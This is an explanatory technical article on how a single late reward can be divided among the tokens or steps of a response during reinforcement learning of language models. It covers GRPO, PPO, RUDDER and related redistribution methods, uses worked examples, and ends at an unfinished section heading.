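# What delayed-reward credit redistribution implies for the reinforcement of early commitments in language model outputs

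## What are delayed reward, credit assignment and early commitment?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward scores the result, and training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. A delayed reward comes long after the actions that earned it. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each of those actions contributed. This problem is severe for large language models because developers usually score a response only once, after its last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a response can run to thousands of tokens. Some of the tokens that matter most may come at an early commitment, which is a point near the start of a response after which its answer, plan, framing or refusal no longer changes.

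### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the usual description for language models. The state is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. The action is the next token, $y_t$, which the model samples from its probabilities $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The next state is deterministic, since it is the current state with that token added. The process stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, and only that last action earns a reward.

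This certainty holds for plain text but not for agents, which are models that browse, run code or call other tools, because a model doesn't choose what its tools return. The number of decisions also varies widely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts an easy school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and hard competition problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000.

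The terminal reward is the single score given after the last token. In mathematics, it can come from a simple check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training reasoning models to put their final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. The rule checked only the answer, so a correct answer earned the same accuracy reward whether the reasoning behind it was good or bad.

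Most requests have no answer key, and there developers use a preference score. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the standard recipe. Paid labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, then learned to give each response a single number, such that the difference between two numbers predicts which response a labeller would prefer. During reinforcement learning that number was the terminal reward. (OpenAI also charged the model a small penalty at every token for drifting away from its starting point, so the reward was not purely terminal. Many later systems keep a penalty of this kind, though training on checked answers often drops it.)

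Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, gives the practical reason for not scoring each token as it comes. Whether an answer is valid or code passes its tests is a property of the whole sequence, and scores for single tokens are hard to specify well.

### From one reward to many token weights

The training methods in question all use a policy gradient. "Policy" is the field's word for the model's rule for choosing actions, and the policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the expected reward $J$ rises:

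$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the change in parameters that makes token $y_t$ more likely at its position. It is multiplied by the token weight $w_t$, and credit assignment in a language model means choosing these weights. A positive weight raises the token's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of larger magnitude has a stronger effect.

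The simplest choice is the reward-to-go, the sum of all rewards from a given token to the end. It leaves out earlier rewards because the token cannot influence them. When the only reward $R$ comes at the end, the reward-to-go is $R$ at every position. Jang points out that treating the response as a thousand small actions then gives the same gradient estimate as treating it as a single big one.

Finer choices need the prefix value, which is the expected terminal reward given the prompt and the tokens written so far, if the current model continues:

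$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, y_{<t}\big]$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that a continuation from that point succeeds, as *TPPO* (2026) notes. This probability has to be estimated because it can't be observed directly.

A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward before it becomes a weight:

$$w_t = R - b$$

Subtracting $b$ reduces noise. If every response to an easy prompt earns 1, raw rewards push up the probability of all of them, but only the difference between a response's reward and the expected reward is informative. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that $b$ does not depend on the token being weighted. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to one, so giving them all the same constant weight adds zero to the gradient on average.

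The advantage compares one token with the model's average choice at the same place. Because the next state follows with certainty and no reward comes before the end, it reduces to a value change, the prefix value after the token minus the prefix value before it:

$$A_t = V(x, y_{\leq t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

After the last token, the value is the reward itself. A token that doesn't change the chance of success has an advantage of zero, no matter how long the response is or how well it ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the total reward, the reward-to-go and the advantage as alternative weights in the same formula, and adds that the advantage has the lowest possible variance if it can be computed accurately. Computing it accurately is difficult, and the two best-known algorithms handle this differently.

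*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for simulated robots and video games. PPO learns the prefix values with a second network, usually another copy of the language model, which predicts the value at each token and is trained by comparing its predictions with the rewards that responses earned. PPO then forms each token weight from the predicted value changes at that token and after it, with later changes discounted by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the weight is the token's own value change, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the terminal reward minus the predicted value before the token. (PPO also stops pushing a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, for example 20 percent, within one round of updates.) PPO can therefore give different tokens different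 weights, but the accuracy of those weights depends on the network's predictions, which the evidence suggests are poor. *VinePPO* (2024) found that value networks did badly at credit assignment in mathematical reasoning, and got better results by sampling fresh continuations from intermediate points and averaging their rewards. *TPPO* (2026) also reports that standard value networks fail to track how the value changes along a response.

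Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the second network. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, sixteen in the training that *DeepSeek-R1* describes. The weight for response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that four of the sixteen are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's weight, which is called uniform credit. Common versions also divide by the response's length, which changes the weights between responses but not within one. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses.

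### Kinds of early commitment

A response most obviously commits to its final answer, such as a number, a multiple-choice option, or a yes or no. For an agent, the counterpart is an action, such as choosing a tool or wording a search query. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats these choices as answers and tracks them in the same way. An agent can make such a choice very early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. Before the model had produced any reasoning tokens, the classifier could in some cases predict whether it would call a tool.

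A plan or method is a looser commitment. A solution that sets out to prove a claim by induction may still succeed or fail, but the choice rules out whatever another method would have produced. A framing, meaning how a response interprets the request, is looser still. A response can treat a question about whether a contract is fair as a question of law or of price, and a response that accepts a false premise in its first sentence will tend to build on it. The choice between refusing and complying often takes up only the opening words, and it determines what kind of text follows.

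These commitments can occur at different points in one response, and some are easier to study than others. A program can compare two numbers or two tool names, but deciding whether two passages follow the same plan takes judgement.

An early commitment is premature if it comes before the reasoning that should support it. This depends on the problem as well as on the commitment's position in the output. On an easy question there may be nothing more to work out, so committing early is not in itself a fault.

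### When an answer settles and when it appears

A language model may settle on an answer before the answer appears in its text. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the two moments separately. Answer onset is the first token at which a program can read the answer from the text. Commitment time is the first position before onset from which the model's probabilities favour the eventual answer by a clear margin and do not switch again. In the paper's simplest task, a small model had to write five lines on whether a sum of four numbers is even, with the verdict last. On average, the verdict became readable after 43 tokens, and the model's preference had settled about 17 tokens earlier. The measure tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not it is correct. In a harder version of the task, the model settled just as firmly on a wrong verdict in some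 responses.

A response may also mention an option long before settling on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that only 37.0 percent of the agents' decisions had settled before the reasoning first mentioned an action as a possible decision. But almost all outright statements of the answer came after the decision had settled.

Here, the commitment point is the first position from which the model's preferred answer stays the same to the end. One can identify it only in hindsight, since a later switch would move it. A constructed example shows how it differs from the place where the answer appears. The prompt asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The third column of the table gives the answer the model would favour if stopped after that step. This column follows the scheme in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and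 colleagues, 2026), which sorts reasoning steps into those with no firm guess, those with a passing guess and those with the final one. The prefix values are invented, and the value before step 1 is 0.25.

| Step | Text of the response | Favoured answer | Prefix value after the step | Value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbers divisible by both also count. | none | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 2 | There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. | 41 (passing) | 0.30 | 0 |
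| 3 | Together that makes 41. | 41 (passing) | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 4 | But some numbers are in both lists, so subtract those once. | none | 0.85 | +0.65 |
| 5 | They are the multiples of 12, and there are 8. | 33 (final) | 0.97 | +0.12 |
| 6 | Test the method on the numbers up to 12. | 33 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 7 | There, 4, 6, 8 and 12 qualify, which is four numbers. | 33 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 8 | The method gives 3 + 2 − 1, also four. | 33 | 0.97 | 0 |
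| 9 | So the method holds. | 33 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 10 | The answer is 33. | 33 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

The response sets its framing at step 1 and its method at step 4, and the method brings the largest rise in value. The answer settles at step 5 and appears at step 10. A wrong answer appeared at step 3, but the response did not commit to it. If the response had gone straight from step 3 to "The answer is 41", it would have committed prematurely at step 2, because it had not yet dealt with the numbers that fall in both lists.

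If this response is one of the four correct ones in the GRPO group above, every token in it gets an advantage of +1.73. The mistaken total at step 3 gets the same advantage as the correction at step 4 and the checks in steps 6 to 9, which changed nothing. In the version that ends with 41, every token gets −0.58, including the correct count in step 2. Exact advantages would have differed across these steps.

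Uniform credit does not necessarily train the wrong openings. Han and Hu note that replacing the advantage with the terminal reward does not change the expected gradient, so the misplaced credit should average out over enough samples. In practice, training uses only a handful of responses per prompt and imperfect value estimates. Some methods also change the reward itself by spreading the same total along the sequence, which is known as reward redistribution. All three factors can affect how the first few tokens are trained, and much of the response may already be decided after those tokens. If the reward comes only at the end, what determines how strongly training reinforces the opening?

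## How does RUDDER move a late reward to the steps that earned it?

RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) replaces one late reward with smaller rewards at the steps that changed the expected outcome. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed the method on games and grid puzzles, not on text. But their theory covers any sequence of decisions that ends in a reward, so it also specifies exactly how much of the reward the opening of a response should get. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists RUDDER alongside related methods that fit a reward to each step by least squares or divide the total evenly.

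In this literature an episode is one complete run, such as one whole response, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

### Why delay slows learning

There are two standard ways to learn what a step is worth, and a long delay harms both. Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate of each step's value. Whenever it meets a step, it corrects the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step:

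$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Suppose that all estimates start at zero, the only reward comes at the end, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is below 1. The first episode corrects only the last step, because every other step has a successor whose estimate is still zero. The second episode can correct the step before it, but only by $\alpha^2$ times the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a step $i$ places before the last one gets its first correction after $i$ further episodes at the earliest, and that this correction is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $i = 10$, that is one hundred-billionth of the reward. The estimates for early steps therefore stay biased toward their starting values for a long time.

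Eligibility traces send each correction back to all earlier steps at once, but multiply it by $\lambda$ for each step back. At $\lambda = 0.9$, about 12 percent of the correction is left after 20 steps and less than 0.003 percent after 100. The $\lambda$ in PPO shrinks late value changes in the same way.

Monte Carlo estimation avoids this bias by averaging the complete returns of the episodes that passed through a step. GRPO's uniform credit is a Monte Carlo estimate. The weakness of these estimates is their variance. The variance of the return at one step equals the variance introduced at that step plus the average variance at the next, so randomness near the end adds to the variance of every earlier step that can lead to it. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the number of affected estimates at first grows exponentially with the delay.

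Suppose one opening gives a response a 30 percent chance of success and another gives it 25 percent, and each finished response is scored only 1 or 0. It takes about 160 responses from each opening before the standard error of the estimated difference is as small as the true difference. A group of sixteen, as in the GRPO example, is far too small to tell the two openings apart.

The ml-jku group's blog post *RUDDER* explains the remedy with the example of a watchmaker deciding whether repairing a certain brand of watch is profitable. Delivery costs come after the decision and vary with snow, traffic jams and flat tyres. Averaging the final profit over many watches would eventually give the answer. It is quicker to learn what a flat tyre costs and attribute that cost to it, so that only the costs that depend on the brand remain in the comparison.

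### Same total, same best policy

Moving rewards around could easily change what a system learns to do. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use return-equivalence to rule this out. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and give every policy the same expected return. A reward redistribution meets the stricter condition of keeping the expected return of every episode the same.

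Theorem 1 of the RUDDER paper is that a process with a delayed reward and the same process with a redistributed reward have the same optimal policies. The proof uses the definition of an optimal policy as one with the highest expected return. If each policy has the same expected return in both processes, the same policies are optimal in both.

Theorem 1 applies to bad redistributions as well as good ones. A scheme could assign the whole reward to the first token, or split it across every seventh token, and the optimal policies would still be the same. The theorem therefore does not establish how fast a learner approaches an optimal policy or whether it reaches one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove, because training can settle at stable points that are not optimal.

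### The optimal redistribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of all future rewards is zero, so that no reward is delayed. ml-jku compares this to a ledger of expected reward. Whenever the expectation changes, the process immediately gives the difference as reward, which returns the balance to zero.

The condition determines the rewards. The Q-value $q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected return after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. By Theorem 2, a redistribution is optimal for the policy $\pi$ exactly when each expected reward is the difference of two consecutive Q-values of the original process:

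$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t\big] = q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Each condition implies the other. If the rewards are these differences, the rewards still to come add up to the final Q-value minus the current one. The current Q-value is the expected final Q-value, so the expected sum of future rewards is zero. Conversely, if that expected sum is zero at every point, the rewards given so far must add up to the expected return at that point, so each new reward must equal the change in expected return.

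For plain text, the Q-value of a token is the prefix value after that token, so the token's optimal share of the reward is the change in prefix value when it is added. For an agent, the difference between two Q-values also includes the luck in what a tool returned between the two actions. By Theorem 3, the expected redistributed reward still differs from the original Q-value only by an amount that depends on the state and not on the action, so the original and redistributed processes have the same advantages.

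The first step has no predecessor, so its share is its whole Q-value. In the counting problem with the answer 33, the prefix value was 0.25 before step 1 and 0.30 after it, so step 1 gets a share of 0.30 although it raised the chance of success by only 0.05. Each later step's share is its value change in the table, and all ten shares add up to 1. The extra 0.25 in the first share depends only on the prompt, so as a token weight it doesn't change the expected gradient, but it adds noise at the opening unless a baseline removes it.

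Theorem 2 holds for one policy, because Q-values average over what that model would do next, and training changes the model. If the model in the counting problem learned to subtract the overlap every time, the prefix value would already be high before step 4, so step 4 would get a much smaller share. The old shares would still be return-equivalent for the new policy, because they depend only on the sequence and add up to the same total. But they would no longer be optimal, so RUDDER has to keep learning new ones.

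### From predictions to rewards

Nobody can observe the exact Q-values, so RUDDER estimates their differences by return decomposition. It treats the problem as pattern recognition on finished episodes:

1. Collect complete episodes with their returns. In the version for video games, a buffer keeps up to 128 samples and favours those whose return the network predicted badly or whose return lay far from the average.
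2. Train an LSTM to predict the return of the whole episode at every time step. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells.
3. Subtract consecutive predictions. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the new reward for that step is $h_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$, and the first step gets $h_0 = g_0$.
4. Add a correction, the true return minus the last prediction, as an extra reward at the end. This restores the exact total.
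5. Train the policy on the new rewards, and go back to the first step as the policy changes.

Suppose the prediction after the last line of a response is 0.90. The correction applied at the end is then +0.10 if the answer is correct and −0.90 if it is wrong. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also used a version that spreads the correction evenly over all steps, so each step of a ten-step response would get an extra +0.01 or −0.09. If the predictor always outputs zero, the first version gives back the original terminal reward and the second divides it equally among the steps.

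RUDDER can also split a prediction into contributions with methods such as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace a network's output back to its inputs. These methods use information from later in the sequence to judge an earlier step, which makes the rewards more variable, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences of predictions.

Because the LSTM predicts the return at every step, it is in that sense a value function, which PPO already has. Arjona-Medina and colleagues concede this, but they report that using it as one had failed in the early years of the project. In one of their artificial tasks, the early predictions were still too inaccurate for ordinary value learning when RUDDER had already solved the task. They attribute this to learning starting from the end of the episode, where less is uncertain. Prediction errors there train the LSTM to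 store the key events from the beginning. A stored event changes all later predictions, so it receives a reward even if the predicted return is wrong.

Memory also makes the differences between successive predictions more reliable. The true expected return often stays constant for many steps and then jumps, for example when a player picks up a key and again when the key opens a door. A network without memory must estimate the expected return afresh from every image, and each small error becomes a false reward. An LSTM changes its memory only when something relevant happens, so its errors at neighbouring steps are similar and mostly cancel in the subtraction. This argument for memory also applies to a language model's value network, since a transformer can look back at the whole prefix, but it does not guarantee accurate predictions.

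### Explaining away

A network can predict the return well and still give credit to the wrong step. In the key-and-door game, every state shows whether the player has the key, so the last state is enough to predict the return. A network that relies on the last state doesn't need to store when the player picked up the key. The later state "explains away" the pickup, which then gets no reward.

The remedy is to feed the network the differences between consecutive states. The indicator for the key is then zero except at the step where the player takes it. The network must store that event to predict the return at the end, so the reward moves to that step. This works only if the differences are independent, so that no later difference repeats information from an earlier one. For the video games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues used the current frame and the change in pixels between two frames. They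 also trained the LSTM on additional targets, including the return at every step and its own prediction ten steps ahead, to encourage it to register events as early as possible.

Text is prone to the same error because responses repeat themselves. In the counting problem, step 4 gives the method, step 5 fixes the answer, and the last line repeats it. A network that has learned that 33 is correct for this prompt can predict the reward from the last line alone. The table compares the exact shares with the shares from such a network, which predicts the average success rate of 0.25 until it reaches the final answer.

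| Step | Exact share | Share if the network relies on the last line |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framing | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2. Counts of multiples | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Mistaken total | −0.10 | 0 |
| 4. Method: subtract the overlap | +0.65 | 0 |
| 5. Answer settles | +0.12 | 0 |
| 6–9. Checks | 0 | 0 |
| 10. "The answer is 33." | +0.03 | +0.75 |

Both columns add up to 1, so both redistributions are return-equivalent. But the second gives the restated answer the credit that belongs to the method.

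Difference inputs would not prevent explaining away in text. A token is already the difference between one prefix and the next, yet tokens are far from independent. The "33" in the last line, for example, repeats what step 5 had settled. The additional targets are more promising, because if the network predicts 0.97 after step 5, only 0.03 is left to credit to the last line. Preventing explaining away in text therefore depends on a predictor that is accurate early in the response, where accuracy is also hardest to get. Researchers have since adapted RUDDER to chains of thought, where this difficulty is unavoidable.

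### Tests in which only the opening matters

Two of the artificial tasks in the original paper resemble an early commitment, because the outcome depends entirely on the first one or two actions. In Trace-Back, the more striking of the two, an agent starts in the middle of a 15 by 15 grid and makes 20 moves. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points at the second move and gains 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other opening earns 50 points at the second move and nothing afterwards. From the third move on, the agent moves at random regardless of the action it chooses. The immediate rewards are therefore misleading, because the best opening scores 100 points less than any other at the second move but 50 points more overall.

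We can work out the exact shares by hand. All rewards of an episode are first combined into a single reward of 100 or 50 at the end. The table gives the optimal redistribution for an agent that still chooses among the four directions at random.

| Opening | Original reward at move 2 | Original reward at the end | Share of move 1 | Share of move 2 | Shares of moves 3–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
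| Up, then right | −50 | +150 | 62.5 | +37.5 | 0 |
| Up, then another direction | +50 | 0 | 62.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Another direction first | +50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

After the first move up, the agent has a one in four chance of going right, so its expected total is 62.5. The second move then determines the total, and the eighteen moves that follow earn no credit. These shares depend on the policy, so credit can move to an earlier step even when the task stays the same. Once the agent has learned always to go right after going up, the first move alone makes the total certain, so its share rises to 100 and the second move's share falls to zero.

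Arjona-Medina and colleagues counted a run as solved when the moving average of the return exceeded 90, and they averaged over 100 runs. With 20 moves, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes. Q-learning with eligibility traces, a temporal-difference method, needed 186,874, and a related method, SARSA, needed 273,061. They also tested reward shaping, which keeps the original rewards and adds extra ones. They built the extra rewards from RUDDER's own LSTM predictions, and the best variant needed 35,852 episodes. Delay barely affected RUDDER, which needed 996 episodes with 6 moves, while the figure for Q-learning rose almost thirteenfold from 6 moves to 20.

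These ratios do not carry over to training language models. The comparison leaves out Monte Carlo learning, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge solves Trace-Back very fast. GRPO is a Monte Carlo method, so a hundredfold gain over Q-learning is not evidence of a gain over GRPO. A separate experiment, closer to current practice, compared PPO with and without RUDDER on the same task. PPO learned faster with RUDDER, and the margin grew with the delay.

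The Choice task does include Monte Carlo learning. The agent chooses between two actions at the start, then has no further control and moves at random between states that add to or subtract from the final reward. These gains and losses cancel on average, leaving only a bonus for one of the two first actions. The learner has to detect this bonus despite the noise from later steps, as in the example of the two openings with 30 and 25 percent success.

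With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER solved The Choice after 3,520 episodes on average, Monte Carlo learning after 10,921 and Q-learning after 66,141. With a delay of 35, the figures were 3,850, 50,464 and 383,422. RUDDER's lead over Monte Carlo learning grew from threefold to thirteenfold because, as in the watchmaker example, the LSTM learns what each later state adds. Lucky and unlucky events are then credited with their own share of the reward and no longer obscure the value of the first action. This is the best evidence in the paper that redistribution helps a learner judge an early action, but the setting is favourable because there are only a few kinds of later event and they are easy to recognise. In a third task, where an agent could defuse a bomb for a delayed and uncertain reward or run away for a smaller one, RUDDER also learned faster than every other method at every delay tested.

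### Atari games and the method's limits

For a harder test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained it on 52 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game and three random seeds. They compared it with PPO alone, using settings tuned for PPO alone. Measured by average score during training, RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER scored higher on 29 games and PPO on 23. Counts like these could arise by chance, so they are weak evidence of a general advantage.

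The evidence for RUDDER is stronger in games with long delays. In Bowling, the points arrive only at the end of a turn that lasts more than 200 frames. RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins, and the final score rose from 56.3 to 192. In Seaquest, it rewarded surfacing to refill oxygen, and the score rose from 1,616 to 4,770. In Venture, it rewarded moving towards the treasure, and the score rose from 820 to 1,350. Arjona-Medina and colleagues singled out these games, along with Solaris, because success in them depends on a delayed reward.

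RUDDER lowered the score in Hero, Double Dunk and Qbert, despite a safeguard in the implementation. In Hero, the LSTM produced spurious rewards, meaning rewards for steps that had not changed the expected return, and the final score fell from 32,383 to 15,068. In Double Dunk, explaining away persisted despite the difference inputs, and the score fell from −0.3 to −5.1. In Qbert, the LSTM overfitted to the first levels. The implementation mixed the advantages from the original and redistributed rewards, and the safeguard gave the redistributed ones no weight when the LSTM's final prediction was off by more than a fifth of the maximum possible error. This check can detect a poor prediction of the total, but not the problem that explaining away produces, which is a good prediction that credits the wrong steps.

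Both systems scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for requiring long exploration before any reward appears. A method that redistributes rewards needs some reward to start with, so it would also have nothing to redistribute for a prompt on which every response in a group fails.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues name three limits of RUDDER. Training the LSTM takes extra time, so the method may not be worthwhile when rewards come promptly. Redistribution can introduce spurious rewards that interfere with learning. The LSTM also has trouble with very long sequences. For Atari, they trained it on chunks of about 500 steps and cut off the learning signal every 128 steps within each chunk. Responses to hard mathematics problems are many times longer than these chunks. *Modern Hopfield Networks for Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards*, a later paper on the same approach, adds that the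 LSTM is often difficult to train and needs many episodes, and uses a different kind of network to identify the important steps.

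## What other rules for spreading a late reward exist?

Researchers working on games and simulated robots have proposed several alternatives to RUDDER for dividing a late reward. Some methods fit a reward to each step directly. Others work back from the outcome to the actions that made it more likely, or reward steps that the agent later recalls.

The rules can be compared on a small example in which an agent presses a left or a right button at each of four steps. After the fourth step it earns 1 if its first press was left and 0 otherwise. It presses both buttons equally often, and at each step it sees only the step number. A good rule should give a left press one point more credit than a right press at step 1, and the same credit as a right press at steps 2 to 4. RUDDER's exact shares do this by giving 1 to a left press at step 1 and 0 to any other press.

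### Fitting step rewards to the total

Least-squares decomposition treats the return as a sum of unknown step rewards and looks for the values that fit best. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied it for tasks in which the agent learns only the total for each episode. If $R_k$ is the return of episode $k$, the fitted rewards are

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_k \Big(R_k - \sum_t r(s_{k,t}, a_{k,t})\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2$$

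The rule assumes that each step's reward depends only on the state and action at that step, and that these rewards add up to the return. The small penalty $\lambda$ selects one answer when several fit equally well.

In the button example, a left press at step 1 gets 0.625, a right press at step 1 gets −0.375, and a press of either button gets 0.125 at each later step. The credit gap is therefore 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, as it should be. The 0.125 is the average reward of 0.5 divided among four steps. Because it is the same for both buttons, it doesn't affect which one the agent learns to press.

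The rewards of individual steps can't be worked out from a single total, so the fit depends on comparing episodes that combine steps in different ways. Efroni and colleagues prove an error bound that is tight for combinations the agent has tried often and loose for the rest. Their main result is that algorithms can use these estimates to decide what to explore, so that the total reward lost compared with the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero.

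### Even spreading and random subsets

A simpler rule gives each step the average return of all past episodes that contained it:

$$r(s,a) = \text{average of } R(\tau) \text{ over past episodes } \tau \text{ that contain } (s,a)$$

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) describes a rule called iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR). The rule makes no assumption about which steps matter, so it divides each episode's reward equally among its steps.

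In the example, pressing left at step 1 has an average return of 1, pressing right there has 0, and every later press has 0.5. Dividing by four, to match the scale of a shared reward, gives 0.25, 0 and 0.125. The credit gap between left and right is 0.25 at the first step and 0 afterwards, so averaging over varied episodes identifies the first step as the one that matters, even though each single episode spreads its reward over all four. But the credits no longer add up to the return, because a winning episode gets 0.625 and a losing one 0.375. IRCR therefore lacks RUDDER's guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and Gangwani and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work. In large tasks they also skip the explicit averaging. They give each step the return of its own episode and rely on the value network to average over similar steps.

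Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, connect even spreading with least squares. Their method, RRD, draws a random subset $I$ of $K$ steps from an episode of $T$ steps, and fits the rewards so that the subset, scaled up, predicts the whole return:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, I}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I} r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

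This saves computation in long episodes. Ren and colleagues prove that the resulting loss equals the least-squares loss plus a penalty on differences between step rewards within an episode. The penalty is largest at $K=1$, where the solution is even spreading if all episodes have the same length. It vanishes at $K=T$, where the solution is ordinary least squares. In the button example, the credit gap at the first step is exactly $K/4$, so it rises from 0.25 to 1 as the subset grows. A small subset dilutes the credit for a decisive move but does not credit the wrong move.

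The penalty can still help in practice. Ren and colleagues tested RRD on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots that learn to run or hop. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, RRD used subsets of 64 steps, and each method was run 30 times. RRD generally learned faster and ended with better policies than both RUDDER and IRCR. It also beat least squares without the penalty on most tasks. Gangwani and colleagues had earlier found that IRCR learned fastest on every MuJoCo task they tried, while the same algorithm with the unspread reward learned nothing useful.

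However, these tests favour smooth spreading, because the experimenters created the late reward by adding up the robots' ordinary step-by-step rewards, and many steps deserve credit for running. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where one early move settles the outcome.

### Cutting an episode in two

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* presents a rule between RUDDER and least squares, called Diaster. It scores whole stretches of an episode. A recurrent network $f$ learns scores such that, wherever one cuts the episode, the two parts add up to the return:

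$$f(\tau_{0:c}) + f(\tau_{c:T}) \approx R(\tau) \quad \text{for every cut } c$$

Each step's share of the reward is the score of the sequence through that step minus the score of the sequence before it. A second network then averages these shares over the histories that lead to the same state.

RUDDER's prediction for an unfinished episode includes the reward expected from the rest of the episode, while $f$ scores only the part it covers. Unlike least squares, $f$ can account for the order and combination of steps within a part, but the return must still split into a contribution from each part. If the return does split this way, the new rewards have the same expected total as the old ones and rank the actions in each state the same way. Both results are approximate when the fit is approximate. On MuJoCo and a set of maze tasks, Diaster learned faster and performed better than earlier decomposition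 methods.

In the button example, the last three presses carry no information about the reward, so only the part containing the first press can account for it. The credit gap is again 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards.

### Working back from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how much likelier it makes each earlier action look. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $x$, and let $h(a \mid x, X_k)$ be the probability that the agent took $a$, given that it later reached state $X_k$. The value of the action is then

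$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \geq 1} \frac{h(a \mid x, X_k)}{\pi(a \mid x)}\, R_k\Big]$$

where $R_k$ is the reward collected at $X_k$. (The formula leaves out discounting.) A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching that state. The average runs over all episodes from $x$, whichever action came first, so one episode can update the estimates for actions the agent didn't take.

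If winning and losing count as different final states, a win in the button example means the first press was certainly left. The ratio is therefore 2 for left and 0 for right, and since half of the episodes are won, this gives the correct values of 1 and 0. At later steps, a win doesn't change the probability that either button was pressed, so the ratio is 1 and both buttons have the same value.

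A second version conditions on the return instead of a later state. It multiplies the return by $1 - \pi/h$ and is valid only if every action could have produced every return. The button example breaks this condition, because a right press never wins. Suppose instead that right wins 1 percent of the time and left 99 percent. A right press that loses then gets a weight of 0, and one that wins gets −49. The average of −0.49 is correct, but the agent learns that right is bad only from the rare right presses that win.

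Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on a task much like the button example. The first choice alone determined whether the final state was good or bad, and the states in between looked the same either way. An agent that learned from value estimates a few steps ahead failed. An agent that used complete returns succeeded, but did worse as the experimenters added random rewards along the way. The version conditioned on states performed best under this noise. The version conditioned on returns did about as well as ordinary policy gradients, because it also had to learn the noise distribution.

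These were small tasks, and the true hindsight probabilities are usually unknown. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists how to learn them efficiently from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also addresses the practical difficulty of estimating the ratio.

### Crediting remembered steps

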